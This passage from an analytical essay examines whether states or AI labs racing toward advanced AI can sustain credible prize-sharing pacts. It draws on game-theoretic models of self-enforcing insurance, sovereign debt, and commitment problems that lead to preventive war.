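which is 0.444 here and approaches one half as the disaster gets worse. With an even split there is no region at all, since going first earns nothing extra and costs 10. Each state would then rather let the other pay that cost, which could delay even a worthwhile deployment. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful margin of safety.

Modest sharing does much more in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), where three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. At first, half of the industry's final value goes to whichever lab wins a contest for market leadership. Gan sets the model up so that the labs then spend 50 percent of their computing power on research and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If only a quarter of the value depends on winning, research falls to 8.4 percent of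 computing power and the risk falls to 48.7 percent. A smaller prize has this effect because the labs can slow down by degrees and each takes account of some of the danger that its own speed adds. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan does not model who would pay to shrink the prize. A common limit on research cuts the risk to about 6 percent, so deals that restrain research directly, perhaps in exchange for technology, could achieve more than sharing alone.

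Tan's claim that a worse disaster never deters the race also depends on the assumption that each state compares deploying now with watching its rival deploy now, and never considers that both might wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and pause at any time. In their model, the firms race perpetually if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, because each can slow down and expect its rival to respond. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows how this restraint can fail. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop, both may race until disaster strikes. Sharing the prize is probably most useful when neither side can count on the other to slow down.

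Tan describes prize-sharing as a treaty mechanism that redistributes the gains after the race, but nothing in the model makes the winner share them. Tan assumes that states race because the winner will dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically, and a state that dominant could ignore the treaty.

### Paying for safety through a matchmaker

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to close the suicide region without a government that can compel anyone. The model assumes that AI labs could gain by pooling data and computing power, but that finding a partner and checking its compliance costs too much. A matchmaker arranges these deals for a fee and spends the money on AI safety research. This research raises the chance of safety, which lowers the break-even value until the region closes. Labs use the matchmaker voluntarily as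 long as the fee is lower than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one themselves.

Kapelko also gives a simple condition for the suicide region to exist:

(1 − π)D > Iσ/(1 − 2σ)

With the numbers used above and a loser's share of 25 percent, the region disappears once the chance of safety exceeds 97.5 percent. The chance must exceed about 99.95 percent if the loser's share is 1 percent, and it must be 100 percent if there is no sharing. Safety research therefore works much better when the loser already expects a substantial share.

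Unlike the other two models, this one includes a reason to keep paying. A lab that goes around the matchmaker saves its half of the fee, but the matchmaker then excludes it from future deals. The lab complies if those deals are worth more to it today than the saving. This threat secures a fairly small fee during the race, but not a large share of the prize afterwards, when the winner may have little use for further deals.

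The mechanism could also backfire, because research meant to make AI systems safer can also make them more capable. Kapelko finds that if too much of the money ends up increasing capabilities, arranging more deals does not help. National programmes might also bypass a voluntary matchmaker. Kapelko responds that the United States and China already refuse to cooperate on safety research, so they would give up little by staying out. This makes the mechanism more plausible for labs within one country than for rival states.

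### When states doubt the promise

A promise to share can reduce spending on the race only if states expect it to be kept. If both states in the simple contest believe that the discoverer, whichever state it is, will pay with probability q, each spends 25(1 − 2qσ). If they think an even split has a 50 percent chance of being honoured, each spends 12.5, the same as with a quarter share they are sure will be paid. If they put the chance at 10 percent, each spends 22.5, close to the 25 it would spend with no pact. A state that secretly plans to keep everything has even more reason to race.

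Doubt that the winner will share as promised weakens the promise more in Tan's model, because small shares have so little effect there. In the example, the loser's expected share must reach 0.444 to eliminate the suicide region, so a promised even split works only if the states think the winner is at least 89 percent likely to keep the promise. If they think it 50 percent likely, they race to deploy a system worth 25, even though going first would break even only if the system were worth 83.

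States also cannot reduce spending on the race further by promising more than the discoverer will be willing to pay. Suppose the discoverer would pay at most 10 of the 100, given what it would lose by reneging. If it promises the loser 50 but pays 10, each state's spending falls from 25 to 20, the same as under a promise of 10. If it would pay nothing because 50 is too much, each state still spends 25.

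## When is it worth the discoverer's while to keep paying?

How much the discoverer will pay depends on how much it values the other state's cooperation. Suppose that in the running example the other state cooperates all year, learns at the end whether the discoverer has paid, and permanently stops cooperating if it hasn't.

A discoverer that pays s every year gets √(100 − s) + k every year. Counting all future years, that is worth

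[√(100 − s) + k] / (1 − δ)

A discoverer that withholds the payment gets 10 + k this year, because the other state hasn't yet reacted, and 10 in every later year. That is worth

10 + k + 10δ/(1 − δ)

Paying must be worth at least as much as withholding. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ gives √(100 − s) + k ≥ 10 + k(1 − δ), which rearranges to

√100 − √(100 − s) ≤ δk

The left side is the utility the discoverer gives up each year by paying. The right side is the yearly value of the cooperation, reduced a little because the discoverer can enjoy one more year of cooperation after it stops paying.

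With δ = 0.9 and k = 2, the right side is 1.8. After paying, the discoverer must have a utility of at least 8.2, which requires an income of about 67.2, so the largest credible payment is about 32.8. At that level the discoverer is indifferent between paying, which gives it a utility of 10.2 a year, worth 102 in total, and withholding, which gives it 12 once and 10 a year afterwards, also worth 102. If it had promised half its income, paying would be worth only 90.7, so it would stop.

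An equal split, in which the discoverer pays 50, requires a k of about 3.25. Losing 2 units of utility hurts the discoverer as much as a fall in income from 100 to 64, so it will pay 32.8 only if it values the cooperation at 36 a year or more. It will pay 50 only if it values the cooperation at about 54 a year or more.

A more patient discoverer can credibly promise a larger payment, but only up to a limit. With k still at 2, the largest credible payment is 19 if δ is 0.5 and 32.8 if δ is 0.9. Even a perfectly patient discoverer would pay no more than 36, because patience makes the discoverer care more about losing the cooperation but doesn't increase the cooperation's value.

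### How much insurance a credible payment provides

A payment of 32.8 is well short of an equal split but provides nearly as much insurance. At even odds, each state expects a utility of 6.96 under this credible pact, compared with 5 under no pact and 7.07 under an equal split, so the pact captures about 95 percent of the possible gain. It captures this much because the loser benefits most from the first units it receives, and less from later units, when the two states' incomes are already fairly close.

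The loser's zero income exaggerates this effect. The table shows how much of the gain from an equal split each payment would achieve if the states had no other income, and if each also earned 100 a year elsewhere.

| Cooperation value (k) | Largest credible payment | Share of the gain, no other income | Share of the gain, same payment, 100 earned elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 61% | 33% |
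| 1 | 17.2 | 78% | 58% |
| 2 | 32.8 | 95% | 88% |
| 3.25 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The assumption makes little difference to the share captured when the payment is 32.8. It makes much more difference to that share when the payment is small, and it affects the size of the gain itself even more.

Other income also changes what the discoverer is willing to pay, but only slightly, because two effects nearly cancel. A richer discoverer misses the money less, but it also suffers less if it loses cooperation worth a fixed sum. If the cooperation is worth 36 a year in income, a discoverer that earns another 100 elsewhere will pay up to about 32.6.

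### When one state is ahead

When the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the laggard has 10%, the two states can promise different amounts. The laggard would like to promise the leader a lot in the unlikely event that the laggard wins, because that would persuade the leader to sign while giving up the least. But if k is 2 for both states, the leader won't believe any promise above 32.8.

Without a pact, the leader has an expected utility of 9. If it promises to pay x and expects to receive 32.8 if it loses, it will sign only if

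0.9 × √(100 − x) + 0.1 × √32.8 ≥ 9

So x can be at most about 12.3. The leader could credibly promise 32.8 but won't agree to pay that much, so its participation constraint limits the payment and its compliance constraint doesn't bind. It would keep paying 12.3 as long as k stayed above about 0.71.

The laggard's compliance constraint still limits what the laggard can offer in return. If a court could enforce any promise, the laggard could offer 81 and the leader would promise up to 19. Even with this limit, the pact raises the laggard's expected utility from 1 to almost 4, equivalent to a rise in guaranteed income from 1 to about 16.

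When k is 2, the discoverer's willingness to keep paying limits the payments until one state's chance of winning reaches about 76 percent. Above that, the leader's reluctance to sign limits them more. So extra trade or military cooperation would enlarge a pact most when the states are closely matched, and would do little to persuade a state that already expects to win.

### Insurance between parties who can walk away

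Economists have studied similar promises between employers and workers and between neighbouring households. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988), a firm that doesn't mind risk insures a worker who does against changes in the market wage. Either side can leave at any time and deal at the market wage instead. For each market wage, both sides will stay if the contract wage is within a certain range around it. The best contract leaves the wage unchanged while it is within the current range, and otherwise changes it just enough to bring it back inside.

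The same rule suggests how to adjust a sharing pact whose terms are no longer credible. Suppose the discoverer has been paying 50 when k unexpectedly drops from 3.25 to 2, and both states expect it to stay there. The discoverer will no longer pay 50, but the other state should accept 32.8 instead of ending the deal. If k later recovers unexpectedly, Thomas and Worrall's rule keeps the payment at 32.8, because neither state would leave at that payment.

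Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households can sustain when their incomes vary independently and transfers can depend only on current incomes. A pact like this would go back to 50 once k recovered. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, show that households do better if transfers also depend on past events. A household that helps its neighbour today can then earn a claim on future income, so it is willing to give more.

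Ligon and colleagues illustrate this with two households that each have a 10 percent chance of losing half their income in any period. Utility is logarithmic, and a household that breaks the agreement loses only its future insurance. With a discount factor above 0.965, the households can eventually insure each other fully. Between 0.855 and 0.965 they can insure each other only partly, and below 0.855 they can't sustain any insurance.

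Partial insurance in this example is rather like a loan. A household that suffers a loss receives less than half the difference between the two incomes, then makes repayments when both households do equally well. If the other household has a loss before the debt is paid off, the remaining debt is cancelled and that household becomes the borrower. Nobody has to enforce the repayments, because each household expects to need help again.

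Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1993) proves that if the parties are patient enough to sustain at least one arrangement with full insurance, every efficient agreement between them eventually provides full insurance. Their inability to commit then matters only early on.

### Evidence from villages and the laboratory

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on six years of survey data from three villages in southern India, covering 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara. They treated each household as if it were sharing risk with the rest of its village, estimated how much its income varied, and compared its actual consumption with the model's prediction.

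If households were fully insured, a change in a household's share of village income would not affect its share of village consumption, whereas with no insurance the two would move together. Consumption shares actually moved about 28 percent as much as income shares in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to year-to-year changes, it predicted responses of 12.5 to 13 percent, which is very close to the observed responses in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the response in Aurepalle.

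The same version of the model predicted too much inequality between households. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, it predicted inequality better, and its predictions correlated with actual consumption at 0.62 to 0.76, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for full insurance. But that version predicted that consumption would barely respond to changes in income. The later study *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* fits better by letting households form their own insurance groups, which turn out to be much smaller than a village.

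The two versions also imply different reasons why households keep their promises. In the model, a household that breaks a promise loses future insurance and may also suffer a direct penalty, such as disgrace in the village. In the version fitted to changes, the estimated direct penalty is close to zero, so households keep their promises almost entirely to preserve their future insurance. In the version fitted to levels, the direct penalty is as bad as a permanent cut in consumption of 12 to 21 percent. The village data therefore do not show how much of the cooperation depended on the direct penalty, which is the counterpart of k in a sharing pact.

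Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, isolated the first motive in a laboratory at UCLA. They paired participants anonymously, and in each round one member of the pair, chosen at random, received 200 units on top of a fixed income. Each could then give the other any amount. After each round the pair had either an 80 or a 90 percent chance of continuing, which served as the discount factor. At the end, they paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, so nobody could rely on good and bad rounds averaging out.

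Participants who received the 200 units gave away an average of 23.71 when the chance of continuing was 80 percent and 49.49 when it was 90 percent. Average giving was higher in each of the three 90 percent sessions than in any of the three 80 percent sessions. Participants who had taken less risk in an earlier investment task also gave more, as the theory predicts. But even with a 90 percent chance of continuing and equal fixed incomes, the average gift was 55, short of the 100 that would have equalised the pair's incomes.

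Some of this generosity was not insurance, because participants who had not received the 200 units still gave away 6 to 12 on average, which the theory cannot explain. Charness and Genicot also describe an earlier game by the economists Reinhard Selten and Axel Ockenfels, in which most players promised gifts to losers although the game had no later rounds. When one partner had a fixed income of 120 and the other had 20, they shared less than equal partners did, although the model predicts more sharing, and this is a bad sign for a pact that has to work after one state has pulled far ahead.

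### Why a permanent discovery is different

The households and the laboratory participants all had reason to expect their luck to change. A household with a good harvest shares it because next year's harvest might fail. Ligon and colleagues describe a political version of this idea by Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul, in which control of a fixed pie passes back and forth between two parties, and the party in control shares it because it expects to lose control some day. A state that has made a permanent discovery doesn't expect to lose its advantage in this way.

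In a variation on the running example, k is zero and a coin toss decides each year which state receives the 100. If either state withholds a payment, sharing ends for good. An equal split is then self-enforcing as long as δ is above about 0.59. If instead one state receives the 100 every year for ever, it will pay nothing, however patient it is.

Between these extremes, the technological lead has some chance of changing hands each year. With δ at 0.9, an equal split still needs no outside cooperation if that chance is at least 8 percent, or about one change every 13 years. A series of discoveries could therefore support a sharing pact that a single discovery could not, because the state that won the first race might lose the next one and so would share its gains.

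That result depends heavily on the loser having no other income. If each state earns another 100 a year, it has much less to fear from losing the lead, and an equal split fails even if a coin toss decides who leads each year. No constant payment, however small, is self-enforcing unless the lead has at least a 27 percent chance of changing hands each year. Few technologies worth a treaty would change hands that often.

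For most discoveries, then, k has to come from outside the insurance arrangement. The other state might provide trade, materials or military support, or share its own discoveries from a field where it is ahead. Each counts towards k only to the extent that the discoverer can't replace it, and only as long as the discovery hasn't made it unnecessary. For example, a good the other state sells to the discoverer adds little to k if three other countries sell it at the same price.

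In labour markets, too, often only one side might leave. A later survey of labour contracts by Thomas and Worrall reports considerable empirical support for models of this kind. But the worker in such a contract stays because the firm offers something worth staying for, and a sharing pact needs k to give the discoverer a similar reason to stay.

### Can the discoverer insure itself?

A discoverer might still want insurance against other misfortunes, such as a recession or a failed harvest, so the other state might try to hold it to the pact by threatening to deny it help or credit when these occur. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989) raised a well-known objection to such threats in the case of government debt. They argue in *Sovereign Debt* that, under fairly general conditions, a small country's reputation for repayment cannot support lending to it, so creditors must be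 able to impose direct sanctions.

A country that owes a large payment can default, invest the money, and draw on the investment when times are bad. Ligon and colleagues note that if the country can find an account that pays a fair average return, and pays out more in bad years, no insurance agreement will survive without a direct penalty for breaking it. They consider such accounts unrealistic for poor villages. Their data leave some doubt about this, because measured income in the village of Aurepalle was roughly two to three times consumption, which suggests either heavy saving or poor measurement.

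A rich discoverer would find it much easier to save, and before long it could insure itself. If it saved the 32.8 it owed each year and earned a return of 11 percent, the rate implied by a discount factor of 0.9, it would have about 550 after ten years and earn about 61 a year in interest. At a return of 5 percent, it would have about 410 and earn about 21.

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, reply that Bulow and Rogoff take for granted that a new lender will keep its promises. A defaulter that turns to a new lender for insurance must pay now and trust the lender to pay later, even though no court can bind either of them. Kletzer and Wright show that the original lenders can give the defaulter a reason to cheat anyone who deals with it. Potential new lenders expect this and stay away, so borrowing can survive without outside enforcement.

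They also point out that creditors and their governments have generally been reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade, yet lending to governments has been profitable on average over the past two centuries. If only direct sanctions made governments pay, lenders should have done much worse.

This answer is convincing for a borrower that must rely on foreigners to hold its savings, but less so for a discoverer. In Kletzer and Wright's model, goods cannot be stored from one period to the next, so a country can provide for the future only by dealing with someone else. A discoverer can build factories, infrastructure and stockpiles at home, where no foreign lender can cheat it. The governments in the historical record also expected to need new loans, whereas the discoverer has 100 a year coming in. If k consists mainly of credit or help in hard times, it will probably be small. Losing trade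 access, essential inputs or military support is more like facing Bulow and Rogoff's direct sanctions, and savings are less able to make up for those losses.

### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

The compliance constraint assumes that the other state will carry out its threat. But by ending all cooperation, the other state would also lose its own gains from trade and any hope of further payments. A year after the breach, both governments would be better off if they resumed the old arrangement and forgot about the missed payment. If the discoverer expects that to happen, it can withhold the payment, wait for talks to begin and lose very little.

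A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly prefer to cancel it when the time comes to carry it out. The usual way to ensure this is to make the injured party better off during the punishment than it would be if it forgave the offender. In Kletzer and Wright's model, a party that misses a payment gets nothing more from the relationship until it makes amends large enough to give the other party the whole surplus. Normal dealings then resume. Ligon and colleagues explain that this threat can be as strong as a permanent break because the offender ends up no better off than if the relationship had ended, and the injured party has no reason to agree to anything gentler when it is already getting the most it can.

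The running example has a punishment of this kind. Suppose the discoverer owes 32.8 a year and withholds one payment. The other state suspends cooperation and offers to restore it once the discoverer pays 61.6, after which the yearly payment returns to 32.8. In the year it pays 61.6, the discoverer gets √38.4 + 2, or 8.2. It then gets 10.2 a year, which is worth 91.8 when discounted to the year it paid 61.6. The total is 100, the same as it would get without cooperation forever. The discoverer therefore has no more to gain from a breach than it had under the permanent threat, so its promise to pay 32.8 a year remains credible.

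The other state, meanwhile, receives 61.6 instead of the usual 32.8. It would reject a proposal to forgive past conduct, because it would then receive 28.8 less.

For this to work, the discoverer has to pay before cooperation resumes. If the other state restored cooperation first, the discoverer could enjoy another year of it and still withhold the larger payment. The other state must also be able to hold out until the discoverer pays. That is plausible if a suspension costs it some export sales, but much less so if it depends on the discoverer for food or medicine. Finally, a government has to be able to stop and restart the cooperation. If the discoverer's firms find new suppliers during the suspension, they may have no reason to come back, and in that case the discoverer will not pay 61.6 to restore cooperation.

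Debt history suggests that real governments handle breaches in a similar but milder way. Kletzer and Wright note that defaults have seldom ended a lending relationship. Creditors and debtors have usually continued with rescheduled debts, partial payments and new loans. But the debtors rarely paid everything they had originally promised, let alone a penalty. A discoverer that falls behind on a sharing pact will probably also offer less than it owes, and the other state will have to decide whether to hold out for the rest.

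## What if the discovery removes the others' power to retaliate?

In the running example, the discoverer pays because it would otherwise lose cooperation worth k a year. Suppose the new technology also lets it defend itself without allies and make what it used to import, so that k falls from 2 to 0.2. It will then give up at most δk, or 0.18 units of utility a year, and the largest credible payment drops from about 32.8 to 3.6. At even odds, a pact to pay 3.6 achieves 41 percent of the gain from an equal split if the states have no other income, but only 14 percent if each has another 100 a year.

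If the discovery gives one state a decisive advantage, the other can no longer retaliate, so k is zero and so is the largest credible payment. But both states can see this coming, and the state that is falling behind may prefer to act before the discovery, while it can still do a lot of damage.

### When every promise fails

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell works out when a state that is about to become stronger can no longer offer its rival enough to keep it from attacking first. In his model, the rising state (state 1) and its rival (state 2) divide a prize worth 1 a year forever. The prize's total value is B = 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the present value of receiving 1 a year from now. Using force wastes part of the prize, and at time t it would secure M₁(t) for state 1 or M₂(t) for state 2.

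State 2 will hold back only if it expects to get at least M₂(t) from a deal. State 1 can offer it the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. But from next year state 1 will be able to secure M₁(t+1) by force, so it won't settle for less, and state 2 can count on at most the remainder. Every promise therefore fails if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

Because B equals 1 + δB, this rearranges to

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

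The left side is the increase over one period in what state 1 can take by force. The right side is the surplus from agreement, which is the value the two states save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when this shift in power is larger than the surplus.

Now suppose that a war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes the rest. For very patient states, the condition becomes

rise in state 1's chance of winning > d/(1 − d)

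If war destroys 20 percent of the prize and the discovery will raise state 1's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, state 1 cannot credibly promise enough to keep state 2 from fighting now. Suppose the two states are evenly matched today. State 2 can fight now for an even chance at the remaining 80 percent, which is worth 40 percent of the prize. If the discovery will raise state 1's chance of winning to 90 percent, fighting later will be worth 72 percent of the prize to state 1. It can then credibly promise state 2 at most 28 percent, so state 2 does better by fighting now. If the discovery will raise state 1's chance only to 70 percent, state 1 can credibly promise up to 44 percent, and state 2 has no need to fight.

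| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Rise in one side's chance of winning that defeats every promise (very patient states) |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | more than 5 points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

Less patient states can tolerate a somewhat larger shift, because state 2 puts more weight on what it can collect before the balance changes. If δ is 0.9 and the states are evenly matched, the threshold for a 20 percent loss is about 33 points instead of 25.

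The condition covers any use of power that causes losses and settles who gets what, so the first rows of the table are the worrying ones if a raid with few losses or an act of sabotage could settle the division as a war would.

An equal split fails before war becomes unavoidable. If fighting destroys 20 percent of the prize, the discoverer can expect to gain more than half of the original prize by force once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent. Between 62.5 and 75 percent, the two states can still avoid war, but only if they agree on a smaller share for the other state.

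A discoverer that was certain to win would still give up as much as 20 percent of the gains to avoid a war that would destroy 20 percent of them. If the technology also let it win with almost no destruction, it would give up almost nothing.

### Why the weaker state may act before the discovery

Fearon's 1995 article explains preventive war as a result of the same problem. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than because it fears a later attack, which is the usual explanation. This can happen even if neither state is hostile or misunderstands the other, both agree exactly on how power will shift, and both prefer a fair division to war. The difficulty is that the rising state will have no reason to keep to that division once it is stronger.

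Fearon's version is less hopeful than Powell's condition, which assumes that the rising state gives away as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms each year and leaves the other just enough to keep it from fighting. If p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from next year on, and c the declining state's cost of war, the declining state attacks when

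δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

When δ is 0.9 and a war would cost the declining state as much as two years of the whole prize, that state still attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise from 50 percent to more than about 58 percent. The cost of war deters it very little, because the rising state will later use that same cost to demand more.

Uncertainty about who will make the discovery discourages both states from attacking before it is made. Suppose that two patient, risk-neutral states are evenly matched today, that war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, and that the discoverer will have a 90 percent chance of winning any later war. Attacking now is worth 40 percent of the prize to either state. If there is no pact and the discoverer leaves its rival only what it could get by fighting, the split after the discovery will be 92 to 8. A state then prefers to attack now if it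 thinks its chance of making the discovery is below about 38 percent.

A credible sharing pact makes an attack less tempting. The discoverer would hand over up to 28 percent of the gains to avoid a war. If the states agree that the winner will give the loser that much, a state attacks only if its chance of making the discovery is below about 27 percent. Terms that favour the weaker state, under which it receives 28 percent if it loses but gives only 8 percent if it wins, lower that threshold to about 19 percent. Below that, no credible promise prevents an attack. A pact is therefore most useful for preventing war when one state is moderately ahead, and may come too late once that state is far ahead.

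*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war before one state develops it. The political scientist Jack Levy would call most such wars preventive. He calls a war pre-emptive when the state that starts it feels it has no choice but to fight, and preventive when the state chooses war now to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

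*Hedging for Better Bets* gives some reason for optimism. In its model, the declining state does not know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment makes it less attractive for a hostile rising state to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. Preventive war then occurs only when the declining state knows that the goals are incompatible, even if the shift in power is large. This might help two states that could be comfortable with each other's success. It helps less when they are disputing how to divide a prize, because each already knows that the other wants more of it.

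### Sudden jumps and gradual change

Gradual shifts in power need not lead to war. Powell describes Fearon's 1996 model, in which two states bargain over territory and gaining territory makes a state stronger. If small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two states never fight, even though every concession invites another. Each demand leaves the weaker state exactly as well off accepting as fighting, so it accepts.

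The weaker state can still lose everything. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its current share of the territory, δ is 0.9, and a war would cost the weaker state as much as two years of the whole territory's output. Starting from an equal split, the weaker state gives up two percentage points of the territory a year for 15 years. Its remaining 20 percent is then worth no more than a war would cost, so the stronger state takes that too. A sharing pact could fail in the same way, through a series of cuts to the weaker state's share that are each too small to fight over.

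A sudden jump in the stronger state's prospects changes the result. The weaker state may fight to keep a mountain pass or a river crossing, for example, if conceding it would greatly improve those prospects. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this depends on a fixed cost of war, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction of the benefits, and the state being asked to concede has the bargaining power, the jump has to exceed d/(1 − d) to cause a war, as in the table. If the state making the demands also has the bargaining power, even a small jump can be enough.

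Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that a slow but persistent shift can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose one state's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 90 percent in four yearly steps of 10 points, and war destroys 20 percent of the prize. No single step meets Powell's condition. If δ is 0.9, the declining state can collect enough during those four years to make up for its later weakness. If δ is 0.97, it cares more about the years afterwards, and no credible promise stops it from fighting at the start.

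In Fearon's 1996 model, the weaker state controls the shift in power, because its rival grows stronger only when the weaker state concedes something. A state losing a technological race has no such control, because its rival's research will produce results whether or not it agrees.

Some discoveries shift military power more suddenly than others. A cheap new source of energy might earn its owner 100 a year but make little difference in a war, at least for some time. A nuclear weapon takes years to develop, but most of its military effect comes when the first one works. Advanced AI could follow either pattern. If capabilities improve steadily and rivals stay close behind, the balance of power may shift gradually. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a modest lead could become decisive quite quickly.

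Whether a change is sudden also depends on how fast the other state can respond. If a programme grows steadily for four years but a rival learns of it only at the end, the rival faces a single large jump.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, and only rarely from uneven economic growth. In their model, if rivals can see these investments perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters states from making them. If states can hide the investments, some may try to complete the shift in power before rivals can respond, and rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. By this reasoning, a race for a discovery is more dangerous than ordinary economic competition, because states invest in it deliberately and can conceal their research fairly easily.

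### Growing in step

If a sudden jump is the main danger, the states could agree to prevent one. Forethought suggests that they grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small departures from the agreed balance. This would replace one enormous temptation to defect with a series of small ones. Forethought says this requires that each side can see the other's resources and capabilities, that no single move can be decisive, and that both sides care enough about the future.

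Powell's condition gives a rough idea of how large a lead the second requirement allows. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capabilities and that war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. Starting from parity, a very patient state would have to reach three times its rival's capabilities, before the rival could respond, to raise its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, the threshold in Powell's condition. If the odds instead depend on the square of each side's capabilities, so that small leads count for more, a lead of 73 percent is enough. If they depend on the fourth power, 32 percent is enough. Growing in step is therefore both most necessary and hardest when the technology makes small leads count for more.

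It also requires a large sacrifice from the leader, which would have to slow down or help its rival catch up in return for safety from attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to do this, since limiting its new strength or transferring some of it may avert a preventive war. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals compensating gains. Handing over some of the technology could serve the same purpose, as long as it left the other state with real leverage.

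Maintaining a balance of forces is also expensive. Most models of war leave out the cost of deterrence, but Powell includes it and finds a second cause of war. If two very patient states together spend more on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to fight. For example, if war would destroy 20 percent of their combined resources, this happens once they spend more than 20 percent of those resources on arms. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". So a pact that relied on two enormous, permanent military programmes could be unstable even if neither side ever gained a lead.

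### Preserving mutual vulnerability

Forethought also suggests that states racing for a discovery could agree to leave their most important systems open to attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their defences against nuclear missiles under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each remained exposed to the other's retaliation, so neither could hope to gain much by striking first. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from seizing control through AI by threatening to disable the project responsible.

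In Powell's model, vulnerability helps prevent war by making it more destructive. If fighting would destroy half of what the states are competing for, no shift in their chances of winning is large enough to make war unavoidable. States with secure nuclear forces already have much of this protection, and a discovery would have to neutralise those forces to give the discoverer a decisive military advantage.

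But a threat that prevents conquest may be useless for enforcing payment. A state could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invader. It could hardly make the same threat over a missed payment of 32.8, because carrying it out would do the state far more harm than losing the payment. The discoverer's vulnerability therefore protects what the loser already has better than it protects the loser's share of the gains. A threat to disable the discoverer's technology in proportion to the breach would be more credible, provided the loser could do it without starting a larger war.

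The vulnerability also can't sustain an agreement if an attack works much better when it comes first, because each state then has a reason to strike before the other does. Powell shows that this is another version of the same commitment problem, since a state that waits gives its rival the advantage. If war causes a 20 percent loss and the states are very patient, no peaceful division survives when attacking first instead of second raises a state's odds of winning by more than 25 points, for example from 37 percent to 63 percent. A sabotage capability that works only against an unprepared opponent could easily have this effect. Nuclear deterrence avoids the problem when enough weapons survive a first strike for the attacked state to retaliate.

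The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences. The withdrawal did not cause a war, partly because the planned defences were far too limited to stop a full Russian attack. A state close to a decisive advantage might leave a similar treaty at a much more dangerous moment.

Both remedies depend on each state knowing what the other has. Forethought concedes that a state could develop the technologies behind a decisive advantage in secret, which would make balanced growth fragile. In the earlier case with δ at 0.9, a rise of 10 points a year does not force a war, but four years of hidden progress would amount to a 40-point jump, above the threshold of about 33. A state that merely suspects such progress may attack before it knows. Such a pact would therefore need verification good enough to reveal a growing lead while the other side could still respond.

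### How often states have attacked

The effect of expected shifts in power is hard to measure because the records show how strong states were, not how strong their rivals expected them to become. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses this by forecasting future power statistically. It finds that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

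*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that such shifts have led to war only sometimes. Even the First World War, which historians often cite as a preventive war, is a mixed case. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use that power in the Balkans. But Fearon points out that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

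Nuclear programmes provide a closer comparison because a successful one can change the balance of power quickly. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq struck each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel carried out the two clearest peacetime attacks, against an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

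States planned many more attacks than they carried out. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African facility in the 1970s. The Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear plants, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration considered strikes on North Korea in 1994, before a diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time.

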